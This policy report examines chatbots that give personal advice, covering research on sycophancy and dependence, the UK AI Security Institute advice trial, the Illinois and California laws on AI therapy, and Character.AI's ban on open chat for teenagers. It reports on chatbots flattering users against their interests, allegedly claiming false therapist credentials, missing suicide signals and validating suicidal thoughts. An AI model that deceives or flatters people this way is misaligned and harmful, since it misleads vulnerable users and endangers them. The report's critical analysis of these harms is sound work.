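# Chatbots and personal advice: limiting where they may be used versus changing how they answer

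## How advice from a chatbot can do harm, and four ways to respond

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The chatbots that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue what a user has typed. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, not sold for any one use. Companion chatbots, such as the characters on the app Character.AI, offer an ongoing social or romantic relationship. Purpose-built mental-health chatbots, such as Woebot, offer psychological support.

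People ask chatbots for personal advice about a partner, a symptom, a debt, a job or a bad night. Asking how a fixed-rate mortgage works is a request for information, while asking whether to take one out when you might lose your job is a request for advice. Users move from one to the other within a few messages, which makes it hard to write a rule about advice.

Some chatbot advice does harm. Plaintiffs in several high-profile cases allege that conversations with chatbots contributed to psychotic episodes or suicides. Lawmakers and companies have tried limiting who may use chatbots and for what purposes, adding notices, pointing users to human help, and retraining the models. How well each remedy works is still largely unknown and depends partly on where people go when they can't get advice from a chatbot.

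### How common it is

Estimates of how common it is to ask chatbots for personal advice depend on whether one counts people or messages. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. One adult in five had used a chatbot for medical advice, one in ten for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a chart from the same survey. Younger adults are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support, as Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows. Among US teenagers, 12% use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew figure reported in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*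 (Silberling, 2026).

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a larger number. It found that 27% of US adult internet users had used a language model for a social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. This definition is broad and includes people who used a chatbot only for amusement. Just over half of the 27% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or roughly one in seven adult internet users.

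Counts of messages give much smaller figures. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 analysis of ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of them. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages. This is compatible with the survey figures, because someone who asks about their marriage twice a year counts in full in a survey but may send thousands of messages about other things. Some personal advice, such as on fitness or money, presumably also falls under "practical guidance". Companies have begun to publish narrower figures. Anthropic has counted the conversations in which people ask Claude for guidance, and OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress in a given week.

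### How the advice goes wrong

A woman might write to a general-purpose chatbot at eleven at night to ask whether she should leave her partner of four years. He went through her phone, they shouted at each other, and he stood in the doorway when she tried to go out. He has now gone to his brother's for the night.

The best-documented fault in such conversations is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic chatbot would tell her that she deserves better and is right to go. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The preprint of that study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also describes an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict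 of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version and half a version that did not simply endorse what they had done. Compared with the second group, people who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The experiment measured intentions about fairly minor quarrels, and nobody checked who later apologised. But the effect held across personality types and attitudes to AI, so it does not seem limited to gullible people.

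People also rated the sycophantic version's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Companies train models partly on human ratings of their replies, so a preference like this can make later models more sycophantic.

The chatbot also has the woman's account of the phone and the doorway, but nothing from her partner. Even a perfectly honest adviser would lack facts. But another test by Cheng and colleagues shows that missing facts are only part of the problem. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. The models had the same one-sided accounts as the human readers, yet on average they said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. In the conflict experiment, the sycophantic replies were also less likely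 to mention the other person at all.

A reply can fail by missing a sign of crisis. The man in the doorway may mean nothing, or he may be the most important fact in the message. A counsellor would ask about him, but a model that treats the question as a decision to analyse may just list reasons to stay and reasons to go. It can miss signs of suicidal thinking in the same way when they appear inside a question about something else. Some people with suicidal thoughts have deliberately chosen to talk to a chatbot. One respondent to the Elon survey described AI as a place to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action". If the chatbot misses the sign, there may be no one else in a position to notice it.

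Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot that crowds out a person's relationships, duties or wellbeing, and it builds up over weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one three-week study, users were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a sycophantic chatbot as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social contact. Given a choice of styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than for the quality of its advice.

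Switching off a chatbot's memory may not prevent users from becoming attached to it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship topics with a model on five consecutive days. Some models had access to earlier sessions, some had a survey about the user, and some had no information about the user. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. This is evidence against memory as the main cause of attachment, at least over five days.

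It is hard to say how many users become truly dependent. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 39% of US chatbot users think they are growing overly dependent on the models for answers, but that worry is about thinking for oneself and is weak evidence of attachment. The Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed people who use AI for personal purposes and found that 24% would miss those conversations a lot, while 6% reported that their chatbot sometimes discourages them from talking with other people.

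Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. A model generates each reply from the whole exchange so far. After two hundred messages, most of that exchange is the user's framing and the model's own earlier agreement, which can outweigh habits it learned mainly on short exchanges. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade this way. Drift can also start early. In a two-day pilot with 119 participants, Akbulut and colleagues saw their model sometimes escalate the emotional content of conversations, and they changed its instructions before the main study.

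### Whether people act on the advice

Bad advice does little damage if people ignore it, but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that they mostly don't. The paper reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, in July 2025. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time.

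Eight groups discussed their chosen problem, and the ninth talked about hobbies. Across the eight, the researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete suggestions, and whether the model had the participant's personal details. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported what they had done and how they felt.

In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people reported following the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group. This suggests that people often try a chatbot's suggestions, or say they did, whatever the subject. Giving the model personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two variations made no reliable difference. More worryingly, people followed consequential, hard-to-reverse advice about as often as trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed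 the chatbot's advice.

None of this made them measurably happier. On a wellbeing score that combined several standard questionnaires, the advice groups scored slightly below the hobby group straight after the conversation, but the difference had gone by follow-up. Because averages can hide harm to individuals, the researchers also looked for people whose answers on short depression and anxiety scales had moved into the clinical range. Roughly 6–8% of each group had, with no sign that personal advice made this more likely.

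The trial provides only limited evidence that the chatbot's advice is safe. A second model screened every reply and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, just under 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The product then had some 800 million users, and 1% of them is 8 million people. Instructing the model to be careful did not reliably lower the rate. The trial also covered one short session with an older model in a general population, whereas the most serious reported cases involve distressed people and long use. It relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour. Because the hobby group also chatted with GPT-4o, the trial cannot show how participants would have fared without a chatbot.

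### Four responses to one quarrel

Different bodies control different remedies. A legislature writes the rule, and a regulator investigates and penalises breaches. The company that trains a model decides how it behaves. Many apps run on a model that another company trained, and their developers control only the instructions the model receives, the app's age check and the notices on the screen.

| Response | Legislature and regulator | Company that trains the model | App developer using that model |
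|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limit | Can ban a use or bar an age group, and fine violators | Can block a topic or a group of users | Can do the same within its own app |
| Disclaimer | Can require a notice and fix its wording and timing | Can add one anywhere | Can add one in its own app |
| Referral | Can require a procedure for users in danger | Can build detection and links to help into the product | Can add its own detection and links |
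| Behavioural training | Can set duties, but does not do the training | Has direct control | Has instructions, and some further training if the company allows it |

A scope limit is a rule or design choice that prevents a chatbot from being used for certain purposes, discussing certain topics or serving certain groups of users. If the limit covers relationship decisions, the chatbot refuses to answer the woman with the quarrel. The wording matters a great deal. A ban on "therapy" might not cover her question, since she is asking for a verdict rather than treatment. A ban on "relationship advice" would cover it, but would also stop the chatbot from helping someone word an apology. She could get around either ban by asking for a short story about a woman in her position.

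A disclaimer is a notice telling the user what the system is or is not, such as "I am an AI, not a doctor". She would see it above the same answer as before. Luettgau and colleagues told all their participants that the advice came from a language model and asked them to treat it with caution. Three quarters followed the advice anyway. Because every group got the warning, the trial cannot show how many more would have followed the advice without it.

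Referral means a message or action that directs the user to human help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. For this woman, that could be a friend tonight, a couples counsellor next week or, because of the doorway, a domestic abuse helpline. Choosing between these is difficult. People will stop reading a helpline number if it appears under every mention of a row, but showing it only when someone types the word "violence" will miss her.

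In behavioural training, the company trains the model on examples, ratings or written principles to change how it answers. A better-trained model might ask whether she felt free to leave the room, what her partner would say about the phone, and whether she has to decide tonight. It would still have only her account and could still be wrong about the doorway. But she would get an answer to her question, which she would not under a scope limit. A company can combine behavioural training with the other three responses.

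### Three tests

Enforceability is how far a regulator, or a company policing its own rule, can define, detect and penalise a breach. A missing disclaimer is easy to define and spot. An age limit is easy to define but hard to police, because users lie about their age. Rules about the quality of advice are hard even to define. When Luettgau and colleagues built their filter, they asked clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors to grade sample replies for harmfulness. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored between 0.11 and 0.35, depending on the field. The team could discard the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples, but a regulator trying to fine a company for bad relationship advice could not.

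Displacement means that users move from a restricted service to another one, or to no help at all. After a refusal, the woman might open a companion app with looser rules, post on a forum, ring her sister or go to bed. Some of these would be better for her than the chatbot.

A measure is effective if it reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it. Companies and regulators more often have data that is easier to collect, such as the number of accounts closed, notices displayed or test answers that graders approved. Any of these numbers can rise without users being better off.

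Displacement and effectiveness meet in a simple piece of arithmetic. Let h_now be the present rate of harm among the users whom a restriction would shut out. Suppose a share m of them moves to an alternative service with harm rate h_alt, and the rest go without, at a rate h_none. The restriction reduces harm only if

m × h_alt + (1 − m) × h_none < h_now

Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Say the present service harms 2 users in every thousand, the alternative harms 5, and going without harms 0.5. If a fifth of users move, the new average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 per thousand, and the restriction has helped. If half move, the average is 2.75, and it has made things worse. Whenever the alternative is more dangerous than going without, the break-even share is

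m = (h_now − h_none) / (h_alt − h_none)

which here is 1.5 / 4.5, or one third.

A restriction becomes harder to justify as the restricted product improves. If retraining halves the present service's harm rate to 1 per thousand, for example, the break-even share drops from a third to a ninth. If going without is worse than the present service, because the chatbot was helping some people, then a restriction can help only when the alternative is safer than the present service and enough users move to it. The people who move are also unlikely to be a random sample. Those who look for another chatbot after a refusal may well be the most distressed or the most attached, in which case h_alt has to be the rate for them, which could be far above the alternative's average.

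Most of these rates have not been measured. The conflict experiment by Cheng and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, and the hobby group in the British trial also chatted with GPT-4o. Both designs can help show whether one kind of conversation does more harm than another. But assessing a ban also requires h_none, the rate among people who close the app and talk to no one, and neither study measures it.

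## Illinois's ban on AI therapy and the states that followed

Illinois was among the first states to limit by law where chatbots may be used for advice. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. The Act allows only licensed humans to provide therapy to the public in the state.

The bill's sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, described the problem mainly as impersonation. In a statement quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's a law* (2025), he spoke of "horror stories" in which AI "pretends to be a licensed therapist" and people in crisis turn to it without knowing what it is. The ban covers more than impersonation, but how much more depends on what counts as therapy.

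### What the Act bans

The central clause forbids any individual, corporation or other entity to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public, expressly including services that use internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. Providing and advertising are separate breaches, so a company breaks the law if it runs an AI therapist without advertising it or advertises one that nobody has used yet. In principle, relabeling an app does not make it legal if it still delivers therapy.

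A chatbot cannot qualify as a licensed professional because the Act defines the term as an individual with a state licence, such as a psychologist, a social worker or a marriage and family therapist. The Act makes no exception for software that has done well in clinical trials or that a federal regulator has cleared. The definition also leaves out physicians. Read literally, the Act would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

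The law exempts religious counselling if clergy or other religious leaders give it, it is explicitly faith-based, and nobody presents it as clinical. It also exempts peer support, meaning encouragement and guidance from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction. Neither exemption is much use to a chatbot company, because both require a human. The exemption for self-help materials and educational resources is more promising, provided they are open to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. A book on surviving a break-up clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a conversation that adapts to every reply counts as a "resource", but a company would have every reason to argue that it does.

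The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. A large AI company could easily afford the maximum penalty if its whole product counted as one violation, but if every conversation counted separately, the penalties for a thousand conversations could reach $10 million. The Act does not give users a right to sue.

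The Department may investigate any "actual, alleged, or suspected violation", so it does not have to wait for a complaint. It can check advertisements itself, but conversations are private, so it will usually learn of a bad one only if somebody reports it. Many users won't report bad advice, because people tend to like sycophantic replies and have no reason to complain about advice that pleases them.

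### What clinicians may still use AI for

The Act is more precise about therapists' own use of AI. They may use it for "administrative support", such as scheduling, billing and logistical messages, and for "supplementary support", which includes keeping notes, analysing anonymised data on client progress and finding outside resources. The therapist remains fully responsible for the results. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive written notice of its purpose and consent in writing. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

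This allows psychiatrists' most common use of AI, which is help with clinical notes. Over a quarter of the members the American Psychiatric Association surveyed use it this way, according to *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a similar bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or engage in what the Act calls "therapeutic communication" with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

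The ban on detecting mental states is meant to keep AI out of therapy, but it may also block a safety feature. A clinic might want software that reads clients' messages between appointments and alerts a human to signs of suicidal thinking. Read literally, the Act would prohibit this, because the software would be detecting a mental state and the Act makes no exception for cases where a clinician checks every alert.

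The ban on direct communication also rules out some arrangements that combine a therapist with AI. The California analysis cites a study of Wysa, a mental-health app, in which users were three times more likely to complete therapy sessions if they used its AI tools between sessions. Some of that difference may arise because committed clients are more likely to do both. A therapist in Illinois could not offer such a tool, even as a supplement to weekly appointments, if it held therapeutic conversations with clients.

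### Whether the quarrel counts as therapy

It is hard to tell whether the Act applies when a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to leave her partner. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". "Diagnose" and "treat" are fairly clear, but "improve" could cover almost anything, including a gym membership or good advice about a bad relationship, either of which may do more for someone's mental health than a course of treatment.

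The words "provided to" suggest that purpose matters. OpenAI could argue that it provides ChatGPT to answer all kinds of questions, and that any improvement in a user's mental health is incidental. On that reading, the Act doesn't cover the woman's question. This is probably the better reading, because otherwise every advice columnist and life coach in Illinois would be practicing therapy without a license.

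Now suppose she adds that she can't stop crying and asks the chatbot to calm her down. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress", but only in a clinical or professional setting. The Act also uses that term only in its rules for licensed professionals, while the clause that binds chatbot companies relies on the shorter and vaguer definition of therapy. So a comforting reply that is unlawful from a therapist's software is probably lawful from ChatGPT.

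The answer may change if she returns every night for three weeks and the chatbot takes her through breathing exercises, a diary of her thoughts and a plan for facing her panic attacks. It would then be doing much of what a cognitive behavioural therapist does, and the company's defence that it only offers a general assistant would look weaker. But no single message would mark when advice became treatment, so neither the company nor the Department could easily say when the breach began.

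Tighter drafting would not easily solve this. A list of forbidden techniques would be easy to evade, because a chatbot can help someone examine a gloomy thought without naming the method. A ban on any response to distress would be clear, but it would force general-purpose chatbots to turn away everyone who sounded upset.

The Act therefore applies most clearly to products marketed as therapy, which are a small part of the market. Woebot had roughly 1.5 million users before its consumer app closed in 2025, while ChatGPT had several hundred times as many. Only a small share of the questions people ask ChatGPT are about relationships, but with so many users they still add up to a huge volume of personal advice from a product that OpenAI does not market as therapy.

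### How app makers responded

Makers of mental-health apps had to decide quickly whether the law covered them. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing as they waited for the law to become clearer. People in Illinois who downloaded Ash, a mental-health chatbot, saw a message urging them to write to their legislators. The message said the law had banned apps like Ash but left the unregulated chatbots it was aimed at free to do harm. Earkick, another app, stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and began calling it a self-care tool.

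Ash's maker has a commercial interest in this argument, but the wording of the Act supports it. A company with a general-purpose chatbot can claim that any mental-health benefit is incidental, which is much harder for a company that designed its product for mental health. The law therefore puts the most pressure on the companies most likely to have clinicians on staff, while people who can't use Ash can still use ChatGPT.

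Earkick's change of wording points to a different weakness. If regulators mostly check how companies describe their products, companies can comply by changing the description, and users may have the same conversations as before. A more modest description could still do some good if fewer people mistake the app for professional care.

### Banning the service, the claim or the advertisement

Nevada, Tennessee, Rhode Island, Vermont, Colorado and Maine have also passed laws on AI in mental-health care. Published counts of states that "ban AI therapy" differ, partly because these laws forbid different things.

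A ban on the service makes it unlawful for a chatbot to deliver therapy, whatever it is called. To prove a breach, a regulator has to show from the conversations that they amounted to therapy. A ban on the claim makes it unlawful to present a chatbot as a therapist or as capable of therapy. An investigator can check for such claims by asking the chatbot about its qualifications, although an app with millions of user-created personas is hard to check thoroughly. A ban on advertising is easier still to enforce, because the evidence is public.

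Illinois bans both AI therapy and advertising for it, and the words "otherwise offer" in its law probably cover a chatbot that claims to be a therapist. Nevada passed its law in June 2025, two months before Illinois. It forbids AI companies from claiming that a system can provide professional mental-health care or offering one programmed to do so. Tennessee's narrower 2026 law forbids developers from advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental-health professional, or as able to act as one.

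Illinois and Nevada ban AI therapy itself. A list that also counts bans on claims about it would add Tennessee and arguably California. California's governor vetoed what the press called the state's AI therapy bill, but existing state law forbids AI products to imply that a licensed health professional is providing their advice. A looser list might include Utah, which requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

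### California's vetoed bill

California's Senate Bill 903 began as a near copy of the Illinois Act. Senator Steve Padilla's original version, introduced in January 2026, would have banned unlicensed people and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy, including through AI, and set civil penalties. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show that later amendments removed the ban and the penalties. By June the bill instead prohibited companies from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots.

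The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, also defines therapy more narrowly. It limits psychotherapy to services that diagnose or treat a mental-health or substance use disorder, and drops the word "improve". The definition of therapeutic communication no longer mentions reassurance or empathy, and it expressly excludes general wellness guidance. These changes make it clearer that the bill would not have applied to the woman's quarrel.

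Unlike Illinois's law, SB 903 allowed an AI tool to talk to patients as part of psychotherapy without a professional approving each exchange, if the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it for that use and it met federal rules on health privacy. The bill also restricted the use of AI to assess how urgently someone needs therapy. Because this restriction might have discouraged referrals, the drafters added an exception so that a chatbot could still advise a person with serious mental-health concerns to speak to a licensed professional.

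Applied to variations on the same conversation, the two texts give different results:

| What happens | Illinois Act | SB 903, final text |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose chatbot tells the woman whether to leave | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| It takes her through three weeks of treatment for panic attacks | Unclear | Unclear |
| A companion app advertises its chatbot to her as a therapist | Unlawful | Unlawful |
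| The app calls the same chatbot a self-care tool | Unclear, because providing therapy is also a breach | Lawful if it gives only general wellness guidance |
| Her therapist lets AI answer her distressed messages unreviewed | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless the tool has federal clearance |

Descriptions of the bill differed. Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, reported that it would ban advertising chatbots as therapy and add rules for AI in formal health settings. Senator Steve Padilla's office, in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, said it would bar AI from both providing and advertising therapy. The text clearly bans the advertising. It bans AI from providing therapy only if a standalone app counts as delivering psychotherapy in a "clinical or professional setting", which a company would surely dispute.

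SB 903 was also weak on enforcement, which it left to the boards that license health professionals. A board's strongest power is to revoke a licence, which a chatbot company doesn't have. A board could have sought a court injunction, but the bill no longer included a fine like Illinois's. If it was unclear which board was responsible, the director of the state's consumer affairs department would have had to choose one.

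California's Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate approved the final version by 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The bill's sponsors included associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, as well as a health workers' union. As of July its opponents included the technology industry group TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association. Health care groups were therefore on both sides. Hospitals would have had duties under the bill, because it made employers responsible for the AI tools they required their therapists to use.

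Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 on 30 September 2026, the last day for signing bills. The legislative record lists the date of the veto without a reason. The legislature could override the veto with a two-thirds majority in each house, but overrides are rare.

Newsom may have vetoed SB 903 because it overlapped with AB 1979, a broader bill on AI across the health professions, but this is not an especially strong explanation. He signed AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), a guide for practitioners. That is only indirect evidence that he considered SB 903 redundant or hard to reconcile with the other bill. Staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses many of the state's therapists, had worried that earlier versions of AB 1979 might conflict with SB 903, but by August they thought amendments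 appeared to have resolved the problem.

Newsom had already signed another chatbot regulation before the veto. SB 1119, signed on 10 September, protects minors who use companion chatbots and requires operators to have independent child safety audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that children who suffer actual harm from violations, or their parents, can sue under that law. Lawsuits from families who have saved chat messages as evidence may well be a greater threat to a company than a licensing board.

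### The free-speech objection

Critics object that a ban on AI therapy punishes speech because of its content, since therapy is largely talk and a chatbot's replies are entirely words. The First Amendment to the US Constitution permits such punishment only in limited circumstances.

The US Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar* strengthened this objection. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which tries to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Chiles treated clients only by talking to them. Colorado replied that it was regulating a treatment, and that any effect on speech was incidental. The Court held that the law, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it more strictly.

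Illinois could point to two differences. Colorado's law favoured one view, because it allowed counsellors to support a young client's identity but not to try to change it. The Illinois Act doesn't favour any view on whether the woman should leave her partner, or on anything else a therapist might say. Chiles also already had a licence, so the case was about what a licensed counsellor may say, while the Illinois Act is about who needs a licence. States have long required licences for work that consists mostly of talking, including law and psychology. They usually justify this by saying that they are regulating conduct, the practice of a profession, and that any effect on speech is incidental.

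That reply is less convincing for chatbots than for people. An unlicensed person can train, pass the exams and then practise, but software can't, so for a chatbot the licence requirement is a prohibition. The reply also gets weaker the more broadly Illinois reads "improve", because a few kind sentences after a quarrel are much harder to call professional conduct than a twelve-week treatment for depression.

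Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and, if so, whose speech it is. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to treat the output of the company's chatbots as protected speech. Other courts may disagree, and a company could also rely on its users' right to receive information.

Bans on false claims are much easier to defend in court, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. A company that presents software as a licensed therapist is telling its customers something untrue. A legislature worried about lawsuits therefore has a good reason to follow Tennessee rather than Illinois, but a law like Tennessee's does not cover most of the conversations in which people get bad advice.

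### Whether the bans help people

Supporters' best evidence concerns deception. The California analysis describes two lawsuits against Character.AI. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who died by suicide in 2024, alleges that a chatbot falsely told him it had been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of a Texas boy with autism allege that a fictional psychologist worsened his conflict with them by suggesting that they had robbed him of his childhood. These are allegations, and both boys had other things going on in their lives. But they show why a title might matter, since a lonely teenager may give more weight to a hostile remark about his parents if he thinks it comes from a psychologist.

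In December 2024 the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, arguing that if the law forbids an unqualified person to pose as a psychologist, it should also forbid a chatbot to do so. In the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Representative Barbara Hernandez compared AI therapy to getting a diagnosis for stomach pain from someone who is only pretending to have medical training.

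Both arguments support a ban on claims better than they support a ban on the service. The patient in Hernandez's example has been tricked, whereas the woman with the quarrel knows she is talking to a chatbot and has decided to ask it anyway. To justify stopping her, supporters must also argue that the advice is dangerous even to people who know where it comes from. There is some evidence for that, since most people in the British trial followed the chatbot's advice despite a warning about its source. But that argument applies to all chatbots that give advice, and the Illinois Act mostly does not restrict those. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT validated the suicidal thoughts of 16-year-old Adam Raine and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. A ban on false claims would not have prevented or changed those conversations.

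Supporters can also argue that licensing makes therapists accountable. A client can complain to a licensing board, which can end a therapist's career, but there is no equivalent process for chatbots. This is a real advantage of licensing, although it is worth much less to people who can't get an appointment.

Many people can't get a therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental-health providers, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office, which was promoting the bill. Across the United States, nearly half of adults with mental-health needs report barriers to care such as cost, stigma and scarcity. In one survey that the California analysis cites, nearly half of respondents with mental-health problems had used a chatbot for psychological support, and most found it helpful. Their judgement is weak evidence of benefit, given how much people like sycophantic replies,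 but it does show that many would notice if the service disappeared. A ban doesn't increase the supply of therapists. Supporters of bans usually answer that a shortage of doctors is no reason to let unqualified people practise medicine. That is persuasive if unqualified help is worse than none, but the early evidence mostly suggests that therapy chatbots are better than no help.

Preliminary studies of chatbots designed for therapy suggest small to moderate improvements in symptoms, about half the effect of ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy with a human. The benefits appear mainly in people with low to moderate problems, so the studies are weak evidence of how a chatbot would affect someone in crisis. One app's success in a study also doesn't show that an untested app works. For someone on a waiting list, though, half the benefit of a therapist is much better than no treatment.

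Displacement further weakens the case for a broad ban, because most people who lose a therapy app could switch to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. If everyone did (m = 1 in the earlier formula), the ban would reduce harm only if the chatbot were safer than the app that closed. The Illinois Act bans both invented psychologists on companion apps and apps that clinicians designed and tested on people with mild depression. A general-purpose chatbot seems quite likely to be safer than the first kind, but it seems doubtful that it would be safer than the second.

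## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbot characters, though no law required it to. Illinois limits what a chatbot may offer to users of any age, while Character.AI's ban applies only to minors, and the company had to enforce it itself. Many teenagers were attached to particular characters, so the ban also gives some idea of the harm in taking a chatbot away from someone who relies on it.

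Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Users write a short description of a character, such as a film villain, a therapist or a piece of cheese, and a language model plays the part. The platform grew to more than 20 million monthly users, and many of the keenest were teenagers. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied 4,172 members of the company's official server on Discord, a group-chat service, and found that half were aged 13 to 17. These users went to the characters for comfort, but also to make up stories and try out identities. The ban therefore stopped a lot of play as well as advice-seeking. The researchers made this complaint in The Conversation's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026).

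### The lawsuits behind the ban

The best-known lawsuit came from the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he died. Besides talking to the chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a therapist, he had a romantic relationship with a character named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Some of their messages appear in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the official analysis of a bill on children and chatbots. When Sewell wrote openly about suicide, the character told him not to talk like that. On the night he died, he wrote about coming home to her, and the character failed to detect the euphemism and urged him to come. His mother has since settled the case.

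The same analysis gives more detail on the case of the autistic 17-year-old boy in Texas. He told a chatbot that his parents were trying to limit his use of it, and it allegedly replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children who kill their parents after years of abuse. Like the woman with the quarrel, he had told the chatbot only his side.

Character.AI first tried milder measures, including parental controls, stricter filters and a version for teenagers that restricted romantic and mature content. By autumn 2025 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several companion platforms (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, 2026). Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October, citing questions from regulators as one of its reasons.

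### What changed in November

The company phased the ban in over four weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that under-18s would at first get two hours of chat a day, that this allowance would shrink, and that open-ended chat would end by 25 November. Teenagers could still read their old conversations but couldn't continue them.

The company replaced chat with Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure game. According to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, a user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices that steer the plot. This gives teenagers much less room to ask a character for personal advice, such as what to do about their parents. The company also kept its tools for making images and videos with characters. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reported that some child-safety advocates were unconvinced.

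### How the company checked age

Character.AI had previously asked users for a date of birth and accepted the answer without checking it. A guide for schools and families on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, notes that a child can easily enter a false one. With the ban, the company introduced what it called an age assurance model, which estimates a user's age from behaviour. The Verge reported that the model uses data on which characters someone chats with, along with other information. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* adds that it can draw on linked social media accounts. The system moves anyone it flags to the teenage version, and adults flagged by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company.

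An age-detection system like this can miss minors or wrongly flag adults, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In a hypothetical case where 4 million of 20 million users are under 18, a model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults would miss 400,000 minors and lock out 800,000 adults. Lowering the threshold would catch more minors, but many more adults would have to show identification to a company that holds their private conversations. Face scans don't solve the problem, because they can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

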